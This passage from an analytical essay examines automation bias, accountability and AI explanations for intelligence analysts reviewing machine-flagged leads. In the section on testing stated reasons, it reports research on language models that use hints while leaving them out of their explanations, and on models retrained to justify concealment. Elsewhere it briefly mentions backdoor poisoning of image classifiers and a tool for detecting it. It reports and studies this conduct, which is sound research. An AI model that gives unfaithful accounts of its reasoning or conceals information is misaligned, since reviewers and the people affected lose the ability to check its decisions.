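This applies to systems that are usually right, and SKYNET's flags would usually have been wrong. With such a system the opposite error becomes more likely, and an analyst who has discarded hundreds of false alarms may discard the real courier too. Researchers call the tendency to reject a system's output in favour of one's own judgment, even when the system is more reliable, "algorithm aversion". Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly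 identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Five years earlier, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had correctly rejected a computer warning of an American missile launch. Frequent overrides are therefore a sign of a good reviewer only if the rejected outputs were wrong.

### Experiments on security tasks

The largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting predates most analysts' use of language models. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal publication 2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, participants judged whether each of ten aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the tail. They had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft.

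In most rounds, a supposed team member then suggested an identification, and the participant could keep or change their own. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was correct.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect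 score.

These percentages measure how often people changed their minds. Changing one's mind is sensible when the advice is right, so the percentages are evidence of automation bias only if the advice is wrong. The estimate for people with the most AI background also rests on few participants. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could confirm the answer by looking at the guide.

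The cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of these trials and the public in 9.0 per cent, although the correct answer was in front of them. Those percentages also count trials in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues considered only wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, they estimated rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

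The cadets also paid more attention than the public to what they learned about the adviser. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when testing was unfinished. The public barely distinguished between the two. This suggests that analysts might make good use of a system's test record, but only if the record is accurate.

Kahn and colleagues think that West Point's training may explain the cadets' better results, but they could not show this because the cadets differed from the public in other ways. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing between two answers. The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and less than half of the invited cadets took part.

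Both groups appeared to reject correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. The reported rejection rates were 44.4 per cent of trials for the cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public, but these figures are hard to interpret. Kahn and colleagues say they tested advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, yet they count 516 trials for the cadets, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice. The total therefore probably includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

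Neither experiment covers the work of an analyst who uses a language model. The adviser identified one aircraft as friendly or hostile, and participants could check its answer against a picture in seconds. To check a language model's answer about the freight company, an analyst has to open documents. Wrong advice was also about as common as right advice in the experiments, so they could not test how people behave when errors are rare. They did not test errors of omission. Other experiments address whether an explanation beside the recommendation would help.

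### Does having to answer for a decision make people check it?

Analysts who sign off on a report by name know they may later have to justify it, which is supposed to make them look carefully at the evidence first. Psychologists tested this idea with automated aids in the late 1990s and got mixed results.

Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick (1998), in *Automation Bias*, studied 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator with a highly automated cockpit. They told some of the pilots they would have to account for their performance. The automation failed several times without an alert, for example by loading a new altitude incorrectly. The pilots missed about 55 per cent of these failures, although other instruments showed them. The simulator also displayed a false warning of an engine fire while the other engine indicators remained normal, and the pilots overwhelmingly shut the engine down. Some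 later remembered indications of a fire that had not been there.

Telling pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, whichever group they had been in. Mosier and colleagues found this pattern only after the experiment, by comparing pilots with different attitudes. Feeling responsible may make people check, or careful people may tend to feel responsible. The study included only 25 pilots, which may have been too few to detect a modest effect of the instruction. Professional pilots also already know that they answer for the safety of a flight, so they may have learned nothing new from the instruction.

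*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found an effect with students, who had no such professional habits. The students flew a simplified simulation in which they kept a marker on a target, watched gauges and responded to events. A computer aid monitored the gauges and recommended actions. It was usually right, but sometimes missed an event or recommended something the gauges contradicted. Skitka and colleagues divided the students into five groups. Four groups each expected to justify a different aspect of their work afterwards: their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, their response times, or their tracking of the target. The fifth group was not accountable for anything.

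Students who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of both kinds. Accountability for speed or tracking did not bring the same improvement. So accountability made people check the aid when checking helped them do what they were accountable for. An agency that asks its analysts to sign every report but evaluates them by the number of leads they clear puts them in much the same position as the students who were accountable for their response times.

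Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the wider research on judgment in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and also concluded that the effects of accountability depend on the conditions. Accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn of it before they form an opinion and must answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy, be more interested in how people reached the decision than in its result, be reasonably well informed, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

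Each condition prevents a different shortcut. If people know what their audience thinks, they can just agree with it. An officer who knows that commanders want more targets knows which answer will please them. In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham recalled a source telling him that the emphasis was on quantity over quality. People who learn only after making a decision that they must justify it tend to defend it. An analyst who first hears from a review board after the freight company's assets have been frozen will look for reasons why signing was right. An audience that knows little about the system cannot tell whether an analyst checked a lead properly.

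Accountability doesn't improve every kind of judgment, even under good conditions. Lerner and Tetlock found that people who expect to justify themselves pay attention to more information, including irrelevant information. An accountable analyst might notice that the freight company recently changed its name and count this against it, although innocent companies change their names too. And if the system doesn't show which records raised the score, the analyst can't find out by trying harder.

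### Judging the method or the result

Lerner and Tetlock's condition about how people reach a decision corresponds to the distinction between process and outcome accountability. Under outcome accountability, the board asks whether the freight company supplied the weapons programme. Under process accountability, it asks which records the analyst opened, which innocent explanations they considered, and whether the evidence available at the time supported the report.

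Outcome accountability can reward analysts who don't review leads, even though it seems to reward the correct reports an agency wants. If 90 per cent of leads are correct, an analyst who signs all of them without looking will be right 90 per cent of the time. An analyst who works carefully can still be wrong, as when a clerk's mistake has corrupted the records.

Outcome accountability also gives a weak incentive to check when errors are rare and seldom come to light. Let q be the chance that a lead is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal this, r the chance that someone later discovers a wrong report, and F the penalty for having signed it. If a check costs the analyst c, then an analyst who thought only about penalties would check when

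q × d × r × F > c

Suppose that 1 per cent of leads are wrong, a check finds 80 per cent of errors, and one wrong report in ten is ever discovered. If a check takes ten minutes, an analyst has enough reason to do it only if the penalty for a wrong report seems worse than losing 26 working days, about 1,250 times the length of the check. Under process accountability, a supervisor could instead inspect one signed report in ten and penalise the analyst if there is no sign of a check. The chance of being caught then does not depend on whether the lead was wrong, so the penalty only has to seem worse than losing 100 minutes, ten times the length of the check.

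Analysts care about more than penalties, and many would check leads anyway. But the calculation shows that rare errors weaken the effect of signatures as well as vigilance, because an analyst who skips a check will almost never be penalized.

Process accountability can also fail, because a supervisor sees the record of a check but not the thought behind it. An analyst can list two alternative explanations after already deciding to sign. If the agency measures only whether forms are filled in, analysts may complete them and still make as many errors.

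### Punishing missed threats and false alarms

Critics rarely hold intelligence agencies to a steady standard. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe "accountability ping-pong". Critics blame an agency for missing a threat, so it becomes quicker to report threats. Then they blame it for a false alarm, and it becomes more cautious. Within a few years, US agencies were blamed for missing the attacks of 11 September 2001 and for a false alarm in the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Tetlock and Mellers argue that many of the events agencies must predict may be inherently unpredictable, so some errors of each kind are inevitable. If critics punish whichever kind of error happened last, an agency may swing between the two without getting better at telling real threats from false ones.

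Suppose an analyst estimates that a lead has probability p of being real, and faces a penalty M for rejecting a real lead and F for signing a false one. The expected penalty is pM for rejecting the lead and (1 − p)F for signing it. Signing therefore has the lower expected penalty when p is greater than F / (F + M).

Now suppose that the 1,000 leads in the queue consist of 500 with a 5 per cent chance of being real, 300 with a 30 per cent chance, 150 with a 70 per cent chance and 50 with a 96 per cent chance. On average, 268 of them are real. The analysts estimate these chances correctly under all three regimes, and only the penalties change:

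| What the agency punishes | Penalty for a false alarm | Penalty for a missed threat | Analysts sign above | Leads signed | Signed but false | Real but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly missed threats | 1 | 9 | 10% | 500 | 257 | 25 |
| Both equally | 1 | 1 | 50% | 200 | 47 | 115 |
| Mostly false alarms | 9 | 1 | 90% | 50 | 2 | 220 |

The analysts sign ten times as many leads under the first regime as under the last, with the same evidence and skill. More than half of the reports they sign under the first regime are false. An outsider who saw only those false reports might conclude that the analysts trusted the machine too much, although they judged each lead accurately and responded to the penalties.

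Either set of penalties can be reasonable, depending on the next step. Signing off on a lead with a 10 per cent chance of being right may be justified before checking another satellite image, but not before freezing a company's assets or bombing a house. Problems arise when the analyst's penalties don't match the harm to others. An analyst who faces a penalty of 9 for a missed supplier and 1 for a false accusation has no personal reason to fully weigh the innocent company's losses.

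Pressure from leaders for more targets, like a penalty for missed threats, can push analysts toward approving leads. Ben Daniel cites an account in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth that, two days into the Gaza war, Israel's chief of staff told the cabinet the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly asked why it was not 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. When leaders treat such a shortage as a failure, a reviewer who rejects a target adds to it, while the harm from a wrong approval falls mainly on people in Gaza. The exchange doesn't show, however, how any individual officer reviewed a lead.

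Tetlock and Mellers propose separating the estimate of a probability from the decision about which errors to risk. The analyst would report a 30 per cent chance that the company is a supplier, and officials would decide whether 30 per cent is enough to act. The agency would judge analysts on the accuracy of their probabilities over many cases, which would make it harder for critics to accuse them of favouring one side.

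The Brier score is a common measure of how accurate an analyst's probability estimates are. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a real case and 0 for a false one, so lower scores are better. If leads of a certain type are real 30 per cent of the time, an analyst who reports 30 per cent will average 0.21. An analyst who reports 90 per cent for fear of missing a threat will average 0.57, and one who reports 5 per cent for fear of a false alarm will average 0.27. Analysts therefore score best by reporting the probability they believe, whether the agency was last criticised for missed threats or for false alarms.

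The score can be calculated only after someone finds out whether the lead was real. Agencies investigate approved leads much more often than rejected ones, so they learn about false alarms but little about missed threats until one causes harm. To score both fairly, an agency would also have to investigate a random sample of rejected leads, which would take time from the same 20 analysts.

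## Whether an explanation helps the analyst catch errors

An explanation can save an analyst time by showing which records to open first, but it can also make a wrong lead more convincing. To find out which effect is larger, researchers have to count how many wrong leads people approve with an explanation and without one. Users' opinions are a poor substitute, because people may like an explanation that misleads them.

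In the freight company's case, the analyst needs to catch the clerk's error. The shipping papers name the right firm, so an analyst who compares them with the customs records can discover that the shipments are not the company's. An explanation helps here if it makes the analyst more likely to compare the two.

### Four explanations of one lead

Suppose that the system flags every company with a score above 0.80 and gives this one 0.91. Its designers could show the analyst any of four kinds of explanation:

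| Kind | What the analyst sees | What the analyst can check |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Eleven shipments of machine parts, +0.41; an address shared with a sanctioned manufacturer, +0.30; an unusual shipping route, +0.18 | Whether each fact is true of this company |
| Counterfactual | Without four of the eleven shipments, the score would be 0.78 | Whether those four shipments are the company's |
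| Similar past cases | Three companies with similar records, two of them confirmed suppliers | Whether the resemblance matters, and who confirmed the earlier cases |
| Stated reasons with sources | A paragraph by a language model, citing a customs record and a newspaper article | Whether the sources support each sentence |

Feature attribution divides the score among the facts that went into it. If x is the company's record and f(x) is its score, then

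f(x) = φ0 + Σφi

Here φ0 is a baseline, usually the average score across all companies, and each φi is the amount attributed to one fact. For the freight company, the sum is

0.02 + 0.41 + 0.30 + 0.18 = 0.91

The 0.02 is the baseline. The 0.41 comes from the customs records, the 0.30 from the company register and the 0.18 from the ship movements. An analyst with 9.6 minutes for this lead therefore knows to start with the shipments. The analyst can't detect the clerk's mistake from the numbers, because the shipments would raise the score just as much if they really were the company's, and so still has to open the shipping papers.

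Suppose the analyst finds that the shipments belong to another firm. Subtracting the shipments' 0.41 from the score of 0.91 leaves 0.50, but the system may not give the corrected record that score. SHAP, a common attribution method, adds the facts one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one raises the score. If the model gives high scores mainly to companies that combine suspicious shipments with another warning sign, SHAP divides the effect of the combination between the two. Without the shipments, the score might then fall to 0.10, so the analyst has to run the system again to find the new score.

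A counterfactual reports the result of such a run, so it is a tested fact about the model. Other counterfactuals are usually true as well. For example, removing the shared address might also bring the score below 0.80, but an analyst who sees only the counterfactual about shipments is not prompted to check the address.

Similar past cases can teach people how a system behaves without teaching them when it is wrong. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 presentation on DARPA's programme, describes a tool that shows radiologists earlier images with and without a collapsed lung alongside each new image, to help them understand how an algorithm detects the condition. In a user study, the radiologists were better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at identifying the condition. An analyst could likewise predict that the system would flag the freight company without knowing whether the flag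 was right.

### Why an explanation may not match the model

Feature attributions are usually post-hoc explanations. In *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, Babic and Cohen (2023) explain why such explanations can be unfaithful, using LIME, a common method, as their main example.

To explain the freight company's score, LIME would make many altered copies of its record, run the original model on each copy, and fit a simple model to the results. Copies that closely resemble the real record count for more. If f is the original model and g a candidate for the simple one, LIME chooses the g that minimises

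L(f, g, πx) + Ω(g)

L measures how badly g reproduces f's scores near the record x, πx defines what counts as near, and Ω penalizes complexity. There is no single mathematically correct choice for any of these, so two developers can choose differently and give an analyst different reasons for the same lead.

The simple model also can't match the original everywhere, or the agency could use it and discard the original. Babic and Cohen illustrate the mismatch with an imaginary law school where a neural network admits students based on their grades and entrance test scores. A straight line approximates the network's boundary between admission and rejection. The line fits well near the average applicant, but for applicants with a test score of 175, it implies that a grade average of about 3.0 is enough, when the network requires at least 3.4. LIME would reduce this problem by drawing a new line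 for each applicant, but then the explanations would no longer describe one consistent rule. An explanation that fits one applicant's rejection could imply that another rejected applicant should have been admitted.

Babic and Cohen compare the method to a court official who is asked why a judge refused a prisoner parole. The official looks through that morning's decisions and notices that everyone who received parole had earned a high school equivalency diploma in prison. The official tells the prisoner that the missing diploma was the reason. This fits the decisions, but the judge may never have considered diplomas. If everyone released had worn a blue shirt, the official could have given shirt colour as the reason.

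An attribution implies that each fact it lists is in the file and raised the score. The analyst can check the first claim by opening the file. The second matters because it guides the analyst's search. If the shipments drove the score but the explanation lists the shared address, the analyst may confirm that the address is genuine and sign without opening the customs records. An unfaithful explanation may also lead the analyst to count the same evidence twice, because it may not identify the record that triggered the flag.

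One solution is to use a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree. Babic and Cohen think this should be the default unless evidence shows that an opaque model would suit the task better. They don't require it everywhere because it may reduce accuracy. In their law school example, the simple model misclassified nine of 150 students and the neural network six. But they also cite work in which a model with three rules predicted reoffending in a Florida county as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system. Customs and company records are more like that kind of data than like images, where each input is a pixel and a readable rule is hard to write. So a readable model might be almost as accurate for the freight company's system, but would probably lose more accuracy in Maven's image recognition.

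Even with images, accuracy and explanation don't always conflict. Turek reports a technique that checks whether an image classifier relied on the same kind of visual evidence it used in training. Using this check to revise the classifier's first answers raised its accuracy in identifying types of aircraft from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent.

### Babic and Cohen on blame

Babic and Cohen also argue that post-hoc explanations cannot support judgments of blame. They start from the philosopher P. F. Strawson's view that blame and resentment respond to the attitude a person's conduct shows toward others. To judge that attitude, we need to know the person's actual reasons. In their example, a doctor who orders needless tests to earn more money and happens to find a tumour deserves blame despite the good result. A doctor who removes a tumour on strong evidence that it is malignant may deserve praise even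 if it proves benign.

A post-hoc explanation gives a reason that fits the output, but it may not be the reason that produced it. For example, a hospital's algorithm might give a patient low priority for a kidney, and the explanation might name gender as a factor. The patient may then condemn the algorithm as sexist even though gender had no effect on the ranking.

The full argument, left for future work, concerns blaming the algorithm rather than the person who used it. It adopts the view, which Babic defended with the philosopher Zoë Johnson King, that algorithms can be fitting targets of resentment. Readers who reject that view can still accept that a board must establish that gender affected the ranking before it blames the developers for allowing this, and that a post-hoc explanation alone doesn't establish it.

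The best reply comes from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, whose position Babic and Cohen discuss at length. Hadfield holds that people affected by a decision need a justification, meaning reasons that are legitimate under their community's rules, even if those reasons didn't cause the decision. A bank that refuses a loan may cite the applicant's low income if the income really is low and is a proper ground for refusal. Similarly, an appeal judge examines the reasons in the written judgment and cannot look into the trial judge's mind.

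Babic and Cohen answer that a legitimate reason can conceal an illegitimate one. In their example, a judge always cites a lack of remorse when giving Black defendants longer sentences, but never holds it against white defendants. Each sentence looks justified on its own, and the bias is visible only across cases. They also think the law accepts judges' stated reasons because people can't reliably know their own motives. That justification doesn't apply to software, since an agency can often choose a model whose reasons it can read.

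How the dispute applies to an analyst depends on what the report uses as evidence. If the analyst builds the case from invoices and shipping papers, Hadfield's standard is enough, because those documents justify the conclusion whatever caused the flag. If the report cites the flag as evidence, the actual cause of the flag matters, and Babic and Cohen's objection applies. Their argument does not protect an analyst who signs carelessly. The explanation on the screen was part of what the analyst knew, so a board can ask whether relying on it was reasonable, even if it misstated why the system raised the flag.

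### Testing a language model's stated reasons

A language model can generate its explanation as text, just as it generates its answer. Researchers can test whether the explanation is faithful without reading the model's internal computations. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it. In 2025, Anthropic ran this kind of test on models that write out their reasoning before answering, and the models often used the hint without mentioning it.

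An analyst can supply a hint by accident, with a leading question or a file named "suspected suppliers". The model may then cite only the customs record, even though the hint changed its conclusion. The analyst can check for this by asking a neutral question in a new session. But this test detects only the influences the analyst thought to vary, so a model that passes may still omit others from its explanation.

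A model's stated reasons also depend on how developers trained it and on instructions that the analyst may never see. Nguyen and colleagues studied this in 2026 with three models of 9 to 12 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model further on everyday rules about fairness and cheating, drawn from a dataset built on Reddit posts, and another version on reversed rules. They then tested the models on 100 dilemmas. In one type, the model plays a personnel administrator who discovers that an unqualified candidate got a job through favouritism, and must either process the decision silently or leak the data to the person who lost out.

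The unaltered models' explanations tended to appeal to safety and transparency. After training on the reversed rules, the models' explanations justified concealment as a way to protect the user or avoid bad consequences. A system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, could suppress or bring out this style of reasoning. The retrained models' explanations also used reassuring phrases such as "setting boundaries" to justify withholding information.

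So an analyst can't judge a rationale by its tone, because a cautious paragraph about the freight company might reflect the evidence, the training or the system prompt. The experiment does not show how often this happens in intelligence work, because the researchers deliberately trained small models to break norms and tested them on moral dilemmas. It also does not settle whether the rationales were faithful, because the training changed the models' actions as well as their reasons, and some of the new reasons may have matched the actual causes of the new actions.

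Nguyen and colleagues defend the use of such rationales in audits even when they are post hoc. They argue that accountability depends on the explanation an actor offers to a forum, not on unobservable internal processes. Their argument resembles Hadfield's view, but it applies less well to catching errors than to auditing a model's norms. A rationale can reveal that a developer trained a model on bad rules and still be wrong about why the model produced a particular lead. Storing the rationale with the model version and system prompt would at least let a later reviewer repeat the question and see whether the answer changes.

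### Do explanations help people reject wrong answers?

Early experiments often seemed to show that explanations helped people catch errors. But in the studies that Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, the AI was more accurate than the people it advised, so an explanation could improve results simply by persuading people to agree. In one study of deceptive hotel reviews, people were right 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent with the AI's help, but they would have done better by accepting every answer from the AI, which was right 87.0 per cent of the time.

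Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. About 100 people remained in each condition after screening. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that most supported the AI's answer. For the logic questions, it was a short argument written by a person.

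On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People shown the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time. With an explanation as well, they were right 88 per cent of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Explanations also produced no significant gain over confidence alone on the other two tasks.

These averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, it made them less accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions. On the book reviews, it made them about 5 per cent more accurate when the AI was wrong, possibly because most of the AI's mistakes there were easy to see.

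Users' opinions of the AI's help did not match its effect on their accuracy. Among people judging beer reviews, 57 per cent found the help useful when they saw only the AI's confidence. This rose to 70 per cent with researcher-written explanations that varied with the AI's confidence, although these explanations did not significantly improve accuracy.

An invented example with 100 leads, 80 of them right and 20 wrong, illustrates how overall accuracy can rise while an agency signs more false reports:

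| What the analysts see | Right leads approved | Wrong leads approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 72 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 78% |
| Score and explanation | 76 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% |

In the first row, the analysts make 78 correct decisions by approving 72 right leads and rejecting six wrong ones. With the explanation, they approve 76 right leads but reject only four wrong ones, so the agency gets four more true reports and two more false ones.

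Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each error does. If signing a wrong lead is five times as bad as rejecting a right one, the explanation raises total harm from 78 units to 84. It reduces total harm only if signing a wrong lead is less than twice as bad as rejecting a right one.

The result also depends on the proportion of leads that are right. Suppose only 20 of the 100 leads are right, and the analysts approve the same proportions of right and wrong leads as before. Without the explanation, they approve 18 right leads and 56 wrong ones, so 42 per cent of their decisions are correct. With it, they approve 19 right leads and 64 wrong ones, and accuracy falls to 35 per cent. The explanation raises accuracy only if more than two-thirds of the leads are right. A vendor who tests an explanation on mostly correct leads could therefore report an improvement when the same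 explanation would reduce accuracy on a system like SKYNET.

Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting evidence for the second most likely answer. In a small pilot, this made people less likely to follow wrong recommendations than highlighting evidence for the first answer alone. In the main study, people's overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two approaches. People were less inclined to agree with the AI's uncertain answers when they saw evidence for both answers, but doubting an answer did not always lead them to the right one. For a lead, the equivalent would be to show the analyst both the records that raised the score and those that lowered it, such as ten years of ordinary trade with hospitals.

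### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that the results were disappointing because, in many experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, someone answering a question about a passage might have to read the passage to check the AI's explanation, and by then could have answered without help. People who want to save effort will accept the AI's answer without checking it. On this account, an explanation reduces mistakes if it makes checking much easier than doing the task from scratch.

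Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 people. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI recommended one. It was right 80 per cent of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path through the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the path passed through a wall. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of wrong recommendations that people accepted.

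The first study compared 170 people who saw only the recommended exit with 170 who also saw the highlighted path to it. The path had no clear effect on overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, which measured 50 squares by 50. Solving a maze that size takes a long time, but checking whether a highlighted path crosses a wall is much quicker.

Next, they replaced the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, up, right". These contained the same information, but participants had to trace them through the maze themselves. People accepted more wrong answers with the directions than with the highlighted path. In a further analysis, the directions were no better than having no explanation. So the form of an explanation can determine whether people use it.

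A third, exploratory study made the mistake obvious by changing the path's colour to blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, but with so few people and only about three wrong recommendations each, the true rate may be above zero. In a fourth study, 114 people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. The larger reward made checking more worth the effort.

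In the earlier penalty calculation, a ten-minute check was worth making only if the penalty seemed worse to the analyst than losing 26 working days. If an explanation cuts the check to one minute and the check finds errors just as often, that threshold falls to 2.6 days. The analyst could also check all 50 of the day's leads in less than an hour.

In the freight company's case, an interface could put each customs entry beside its shipping paper and highlight the firm named on each, so the analyst would see at once that the names differ. An attribution of 0.41 to "shipments" directs the analyst to the right records, but the analyst still has to compare them. A paragraph from a language model is more like the written directions, because the analyst has to find the source passage that matches each sentence. A link that opens the source at the exact passage would reduce the effort.

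But a maze is an unusually favourable case, because the path contains everything needed to prove the answer right or wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues made sure that every wrong path crossed a wall. An intelligence file may contain nothing that contradicts a wrong answer. If the clerk's mistake had also appeared in the shipping papers, the interface would display two matching names, and the quick check would wrongly reassure the analyst. If the explanation left out the misfiled shipments, the analyst would have nothing to compare.

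As an alternative, Vasconcelos and colleagues discuss making people think before they accept an answer, for instance by delaying the AI's explanation. In an earlier experiment, such measures reduced agreement with wrong recommendations, but also with right ones. People performed best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. An agency that chooses the software its analysts prefer may therefore choose a version with which they perform worse.

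### What DARPA's programme found, and the evidence on professionals

DARPA's explainable AI programme ended in 2021 after its teams had tested explanations on about 12,700 people. Around 1,900 took part under supervision, and the others worked unsupervised, often through online platforms. Turek's main lessons were that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, that explanations improved performance only if the task was difficult enough for people to need them, and that the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. The last two findings agree with the maze experiments.

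Turek also concludes that explanations are more helpful when the AI is wrong, especially in unusual cases. Bansal and colleagues found the opposite on two of their three tasks. The difference may depend on whether the explanation exposes the mistake, as a path through a wall does, or presents evidence for the wrong answer. Turek gives no effect sizes for these lessons, so it is hard to judge how strong or consistent the effects were. DARPA had planned to test the teams' systems on common problems but decided that exploring a variety of tasks would be more valuable, which made it harder to tell which kind of explanation worked best.

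The programme had clearer success in finding faults in the systems. Attackers can poison an image classifier during training so that it gives a wrong answer whenever a certain pattern appears. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool that helps a person identify such classifiers and the patterns that trigger them. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than the automated detectors alone. Testers would have more than 9.6 minutes to look for this kind of fault, and finding it before a system reaches analysts could prevent many wrong leads at once.

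Few of these experiments involved people who do intelligence work. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023) came closer. Hood, an NGA researcher, ran experiments during a fellowship at National Intelligence University and found that experienced professionals were more accurate when the AI's recommendations were more explainable. They were also more accurate when they could choose how much explanation to see, whichever level they chose. Hood suggests that having the choice may matter more than the amount of explanation.

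The professionals believed they relied more on the AI when it gave fuller explanations, but their decisions showed no such increase. Their accuracy may therefore have improved because they paid closer attention to the task, and Hood found that people engaged more when they could adjust the explanations. That is encouraging for analysts, who are experienced and could be allowed to adjust explanations too. But greater overall accuracy doesn't show that the professionals caught more of the AI's errors, as the example of the 100 leads illustrates.

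A broader review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), gives reason for caution about adding a human reviewer at all. It combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combining them brought gains when the people were better than the AI, and losses when the AI was better.

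The comparison was with the better of the person alone and the AI alone, which is a demanding standard, so the result does not show that AI made people worse than they would have been by themselves. It does suggest that an analyst who reviews a highly accurate system may add errors by rejecting correct leads. An agency might still want the review, because someone has to answer for the report and because accepting a false lead and rejecting a correct one can do different amounts of harm. But it can't assume that giving analysts an explanation and requiring their signature makes the leads more accurate.

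Simpler information may be as useful as an explanation. Bansal and colleagues adjusted the AI's confidence figures for the reviews to better match how often it was right, and people did as well with those figures as with explanations. The West Point cadets in 2025 saw no explanations, but they paid attention to whether the AI had been thoroughly tested. An agency that knows a system's error rate for a certain kind of lead could easily display it beside the score. The analyst would then know how much to doubt the freight company's file, but not which record in it might be wrong.

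None of these aids helps the analyst catch an error of omission if the interface explains only flagged leads. The second company, the one actually shipping missile parts, scores 0.62 and never appears in the queue. The system could produce an attribution or a counterfactual for that score as easily as for the first company's, but the analyst would have to open the file without being prompted.

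## How a wrong report spreads after it is signed

Suppose the analyst misses the clerk's error and signs the report on the freight company. Within a day, it reaches a sanctions office, a military command and analysts at two other agencies. These readers see a finished report in the usual layout, with numbered endnotes and the agency's name at the top, but not the queue, the score of 0.91 or the customs entries behind it.

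### What drops out as a report travels

As people rewrite the claim for new readers, it might change like this:

| Version | What it contains | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's notes | System flag, 0.91. Eleven customs entries under the company's name. Shipping papers not yet compared. | |
| Signed report | The company has probably shipped machine parts to the weapons programme (endnote: customs records). | The score, the system's part in the finding, and the missing comparison |
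| Summary for officials | A freight company is supplying the weapons programme. | "Probably", and the endnote |
| Another agency's report | Intelligence reporting identifies the company as a supplier. | Any route back to the customs records |

Each person who shortens the report has an ordinary reason. The analyst leaves out the system's score because it would mean little to an outsider, and whoever writes the summary has room for only one line. The last version omits both the source of the claim and the doubt that came with it.

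Endnotes like those Directive 206 requires slow the spread of a wrong report, since its readers can still find the customs records. But endnotes don't record which checks the analyst skipped. A reader who looks up the records will find eleven shipments under the company's name, as the report claims.

Readers can also misunderstand the signature. The analyst may sign to confirm that the draft follows from the records on file, while a reader in the sanctions office may think the signature means someone verified the shipments. Neither notices the difference because they never discuss it.

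Relying on a colleague's signed work is usually sensible. An official who reads 30 reports a day can't recheck the sources of each one, and an agency where everyone rechecked everything would produce very little. But relying on signed work fails when everyone assumes someone else has checked a report and nobody has.

A wrong report misleads readers more when they mistake copies of it for confirmation. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a company is a supplier, and that a report saying so is four times as likely to appear if the company is a supplier as if it is not. After one report, the official's estimate should rise to about 31 per cent. If the official then reads two more reports, both derived from the first, the estimate should not change. An official who treats all three as independent evidence will reach about 88 per cent, which Directive 203 would express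 as "very likely".

Withdrawing a report is also harder than sending it. The agency can issue a corrected report, but it may not know who has copied the original claim. If the sanctions office has listed the company and a bank has copied the list, each has to make its own correction, and the company may keep losing business after the agency admits the mistake.

### The problem of many hands

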